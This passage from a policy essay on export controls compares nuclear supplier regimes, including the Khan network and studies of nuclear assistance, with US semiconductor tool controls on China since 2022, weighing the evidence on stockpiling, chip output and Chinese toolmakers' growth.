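Once the suppliers decided to act, they moved quickly. Stewart reports that the working group on dual-use goods met four times in nine months and had a text by early 1992. This supports his view that the earlier delay was due more to a lack of political will than to technical difficulty.

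### The Khan network

Pakistan's programme later became a supplier itself. From the late 1980s until 2003, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

Supplier rules rely on exporters asking their governments for licences. Khan's associates worked partly from countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, some of which had almost no export laws. Khan himself was a national hero in Pakistan, which the group had been refusing to supply for years, and he would not have received its refusal notices. In April 2004 the UN Security Council tried to close this gap with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have effective export controls.

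The customers' results varied widely. Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but never got beyond a few small test chains. Iran made its first purchase in 1987 and began enriching uranium at its Natanz plant in 2006. North Korea built a working plant, though how much Khan contributed remains unclear. Foreign help evidently saves time mainly for countries with capable engineers.

### Research on nuclear assistance

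Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) compares countries over the second half of the twentieth century, allowing for differences in wealth, industry and security threats. It finds that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive assistance", which Kroenig defines as help with designing a weapon, a large supply of weapons-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. This supports the suppliers' special caution about enrichment and reprocessing.

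Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation*, published the same year, reached a more worrying conclusion. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries with more of these agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they had been in military disputes. Fuhrmann argues that peaceful cooperation trains people and lowers the cost of a later weapons programme, which may tempt leaders who feel threatened. If he is right, suppliers should worry about ordinary reactors too.

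Nicholas Miller disputed this in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that an energy programme adds to a country's skills but also makes a weapons effort easier to discover and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. His argument favours selling under conditions, because a customer that depends on foreign fuel and parts has a reason to comply.

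The physicist R. Scott Kemp doubts that controls on centrifuges can do much. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues from the history of centrifuge programmes that a small team with ordinary industrial skills can develop a simple centrifuge with little or no foreign help. If so, supplier controls mainly slow down countries that choose to import. Kemp concludes that governments should do more to reduce the desire for nuclear weapons.

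Pakistan, Iran and Libya all went abroad for help, presumably to save time, which counts against Kemp's argument. Simple centrifuges also enrich so little uranium that a country needs thousands of them to make one bomb a year, and that many machines take a long time to build and run reliably. Even so, his argument is serious for old technology, because a control loses force as the item becomes easier to make, whatever the suppliers agree.

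### Why the cause is hard to establish

Countries that want nuclear weapons are also the most likely to seek sensitive equipment, which can make the equipment seem more important than it is. Suppose 10 countries out of 100 want the bomb, and half of them will succeed with or without help. Eight of the ten buy sensitive equipment, and four of those eight get the bomb. One of the two that buy nothing also gets it. Another 12 countries buy the equipment for peaceful reasons and never build a weapon.

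A researcher would find that 4 of the 20 buyers (20 per cent) got the bomb, compared with 1 of the 80 other countries (1.25 per cent). Buyers would look sixteen times as likely to get it, even though the equipment made no difference to any of them.

Kroenig and Fuhrmann try to correct for this by including visible signs of motive, such as rivalries and military disputes. But governments hide their intentions, as Iraq did. The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because suppliers refuse the buyers they fear most, so some very determined countries appear in the data as having received little help. Only about ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so the results can also depend on how a researcher classifies one or two of them.

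Case studies avoid some of these problems because they follow one decision at a time. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) examines American attempts in the 1970s to keep Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from making their own nuclear fuel, and calls the record mixed. The United States was most successful where a country's leaders thought their relationship with Washington was vital and a fuel plant would endanger it. Offers of guaranteed fuel mattered less, since most countries could already buy fuel on the open market.

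Iran's case shows how hard it is to credit supplier controls with an outcome, even in a single country. Between 1974 and 1978 American negotiators offered the Shah a reprocessing plant under multinational ownership, then an arrangement that would let the United States buy back spent fuel. Iran turned down both. The Americans worried that stricter terms would make the Shah turn to France or West Germany instead. Iran never got its reprocessing plant, but the revolution ended the talks before it became clear whether American terms would have prevented one.

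### Chinese tool purchases since 2022

Researchers studying controls on chipmaking tools face a similar difficulty, and they have only one country to examine. China wanted its own toolmakers long before the controls, and nobody can observe how its industry would have developed without the controls. Analysts therefore compare the years before and after October 2022, when the main American controls began.

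Purchases rose steeply over that period. The spending figures below come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, and the figures for lithography machines come from Chris McGuire's testimony to a congressional committee, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025). McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who earlier worked on export controls at the White House and State Department.

| China's purchases | Before or as the controls began | 2024 |
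|---|---|---|
| Spending with the five largest toolmakers | About $23 billion (2022) | $38 billion |
| China's share of those firms' revenue | About 25 per cent (2022) | 39 per cent |
| Immersion DUV machines from ASML | 15 to 20 a year (2021 and 2022) | About 90 |

The 66 per cent rise in spending is weak evidence that the controls failed, because they covered only the most advanced tools and certain customers, and most of what China bought was legal. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, argues that Chinese firms were mostly buying early because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought and would probably buy less. Many of the machines had apparently not yet been installed.

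Stockpiling explains when the machines were bought, but they could still be harmful, and the spending figures don't show which chips they will make. The rise in spending is therefore good evidence that announcing controls in stages encourages buyers to hurry, but much weaker evidence about whether the controls on the most advanced tools worked.

The purchases also shifted between suppliers. McGuire reports that from 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not freely sell to, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 per cent.

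American firms also adapted by making or shipping more of their tools from places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Allen estimates that the three big American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times American tool exports to China in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. His industry sources said that firms first moved this work abroad to avoid rules that applied only to goods leaving American soil. Because of that loophole, the United States lost factory work and China still got the tools.

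### Advanced chip output

Estimates of China's AI chip output vary widely. For 2025, the House Select Committee cites an American government assessment that Huawei was making no more than 200,000 AI chips within China, and an outside analysis that puts production of Huawei's best chip at 800,000. The two figures may be compatible, since according to the American Enterprise Institute, most of the 800,000 used silicon that TSMC had made in Taiwan and Huawei had stockpiled before sanctions took effect.

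American companies expected to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year. The higher estimate for China is about 6 per cent of that number, and the lower one is 1.4 per cent. If the average American chip was twice as powerful as the average Chinese one, the low end of the committee's comparison, the Chinese chips would have roughly 3 or 0.7 per cent of the American chips' computing power.

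McGuire says China's best chipmaking process was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by late 2025. China could not yet make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres in large numbers. Its best AI chip had a fifth of the power of the best American one, and the published plans of Huawei and Nvidia implied that share would fall to 4 per cent by the end of 2027.

These figures are strong evidence that the ban on EUV machines has held China back, because a fab without EUV has to use slower and less reliable methods for its finest patterns. They are weaker evidence about the other controls. TSMC's own progress explains part of the widening gap, and the company might have pulled ahead of SMIC even if China could have bought every tool. McGuire also helped to develop the policy he is assessing, though the roadmaps he cites are public.

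Comparing the best chip on each side can also mislead, because output matters as much as quality. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity, and that it is adding electricity supply very quickly.

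The stockpiled silicon makes 2026 a better test than 2025. The American Enterprise Institute expected China's lithography machines to be able to produce the 1.6 million AI dies that Huawei wanted for 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's best chip in 2025 joined two of them, so that many dies would make about 800,000 finished chips. The analysis that the House Select Committee cites forecast only about 300,000, because China would run short of the high-bandwidth memory that each chip needs. If memory was the limit, low output in 2026 would result from controls on memory as well as lithography, and an analyst who looked only at total output would wrongly credit the lithography controls alone.

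### The market share of Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly, though published estimates of their share of the Chinese market are hard to reconcile. The House Select Committee puts it at 14 per cent for 2023, while Allen's paper gives two figures, 9.6 and 15 per cent. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, 2024), from the same think tank as Allen's paper, gives 21 per cent for 2022 and 40 per cent for 2023.

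The latest figures suggest one reason for the disagreement. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese-made tools were about 35 per cent of the tools fabs in China installed in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier. The Korean newspaper etnews (2026), citing a Chinese analysis firm, also gives 35 per cent for installations but only 23 per cent for sales by value. Both can be true because Chinese tools are cheaper. If the two figures describe the same machines, the average foreign tool cost about 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one.

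Even allowing for this, the estimate of 40 per cent for 2023 looks too high, since the share of installed tools was only about 25 per cent in 2024. The more consistent figures show fast growth over several years rather than a near doubling in 2023, the first full year of the controls. Such a jump would have been strong evidence that the controls had set off a rush to domestic tools.

Chinese toolmakers have made more progress with some kinds of tool than with others. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, their share of the world market for etching and cleaning tools rose from under 3 per cent in 2019 to almost 9 per cent in 2024, and their share for deposition tools rose from 2 to 7 per cent. In the most precise kind of deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time, they still had less than 1 per cent.

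CSET's update, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), puts the Chinese share in 2025 at 10.2 per cent for etching and cleaning, 9.8 per cent for deposition and 0.2 per cent for lithography. These figures exclude tools that a company builds only for its own use, so they could leave out much of what Huawei is doing. They also predate July 2026, when Chinese production of immersion lithography machines reportedly began.

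Chinese chipmakers plan to use more domestic tools. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC, the country's main maker of storage chips, is aiming for 70 per cent but still depends on foreign tools for its advanced products. McGuire thinks that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004.

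The toolmakers' growth has not brought matching profits. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that nine of the ten listed Chinese firms increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins. An industry official quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* describes dozens of firms offering much the same products. The controls have therefore imposed some cost on China, which is paying for many competing attempts to replace tools it used to import.

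### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Critics of the controls, including Reinsch and his co-authors, say that American rules "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools. They accept that Chinese leaders had wanted this for decades. But Chinese fabs often ignored their government's policy and bought the best machines available, which were frequently American. After October 2022 the fabs had a commercial reason to follow that policy, because an American supplier might have to stop supplying them at any time.

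Reinsch and colleagues cite a finding that local firms won 47 per cent of Chinese chipmakers' equipment tenders between January and August 2023. The ten largest Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 39 per cent in the first half of that year. Companies also told the researchers that Chinese officials were making fabs buy most of their tools from an approved list of domestic suppliers. A study by the New York Federal Reserve found that after the United States added Chinese companies to its restricted list, the non-American firms selling to them earned more.

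This evidence shows that Chinese toolmakers grew after the controls, but not how fast they would have grown without them. All toolmakers, including American ones, were selling more in China at the time. The interviews are also hard to check, and the firms interviewed would like to sell more to China. Reinsch and colleagues disclose that the toolmakers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation paid for their report. But observers with less at stake agree with part of it. CSET thinks the controls "almost certainly" helped to increase demand for Chinese tools, and Yicai's Chinese industry sources say the controls sped up the industry's growth.

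Allen replies first that China's push for domestic tools predates the main controls. A Chinese government plan of September 2015 already set targets for these tools, including immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the main controls. Research spending by the eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, and its growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. China also came to dominate solar panels and became a leader in electric cars without American controls to provoke it.

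CNAS takes the same view of lithography. It argues that new restrictions would not change a goal China has pursued for over a decade, but would slow its progress by forcing a limited number of skilled engineers to choose between repairing old machines and developing new ones.

Allen cautions that the slower growth in research spending might mean that Chinese firms lost foreign parts and advice, or that their customers were stockpiling imports and had less to spend at home. His figures also leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, where a reaction to the controls would probably be largest.

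One of Allen's examples partly supports his opponents. In 2019, when no significant controls applied to YMTC, the company put more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to work on removing American technology. It did so because the United States had cut off the telecommunications firm ZTE the year before. YMTC's decision shows that a firm may pursue self-reliance before it faces significant controls itself, but also that the fear of controls can be enough to make it do so. Allen accepts that the controls increased China's desire for its own tools, but denies that desire alone produces them.

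The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose a country would need 20 years to build a machine if it could import the machine freely, and 15 years if suppliers refused to sell. The refusal speeds up self-reliance by five years, but the country goes without the machine for 15 years, when it could have had it from the start under free trade. The suppliers lose their sales and their ability to cut the country off between years 15 and 20.

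On these numbers, a supplier that fears what the machine can do now should refuse to sell it, while one that mainly wants to keep some influence for a future crisis might prefer to sell. But if the country can buy a similar machine elsewhere, refusing does little except leave it without one for a few months and encourage a domestic rival.

That is close to the real difference between lithography and other tools. Reinsch and his co-authors call EUV a prime example of the power of export controls, so they don't dispute McGuire's view of it. They object to broad American controls on etching, deposition, inspection and testing tools, which Chinese fabs can often buy from Japanese, Korean or local firms instead. CSET's market shares suggest they are right to separate the two groups, although its finding on the most precise deposition tools shows that some machines outside lithography are also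 very hard to replace.

Both CSIS papers are most critical of controls that only some suppliers apply. Allen argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy, including foreign substitution and Chinese investment, with few of the benefits. Reinsch and his co-authors want Washington to limit further unilateral controls and offer allies incentives to join common ones. The same problem arose with Pakistan's nuclear programme. In 1976 British officials had found the right component to control, but refusing to sell it was of little use while firms in other countries still could.
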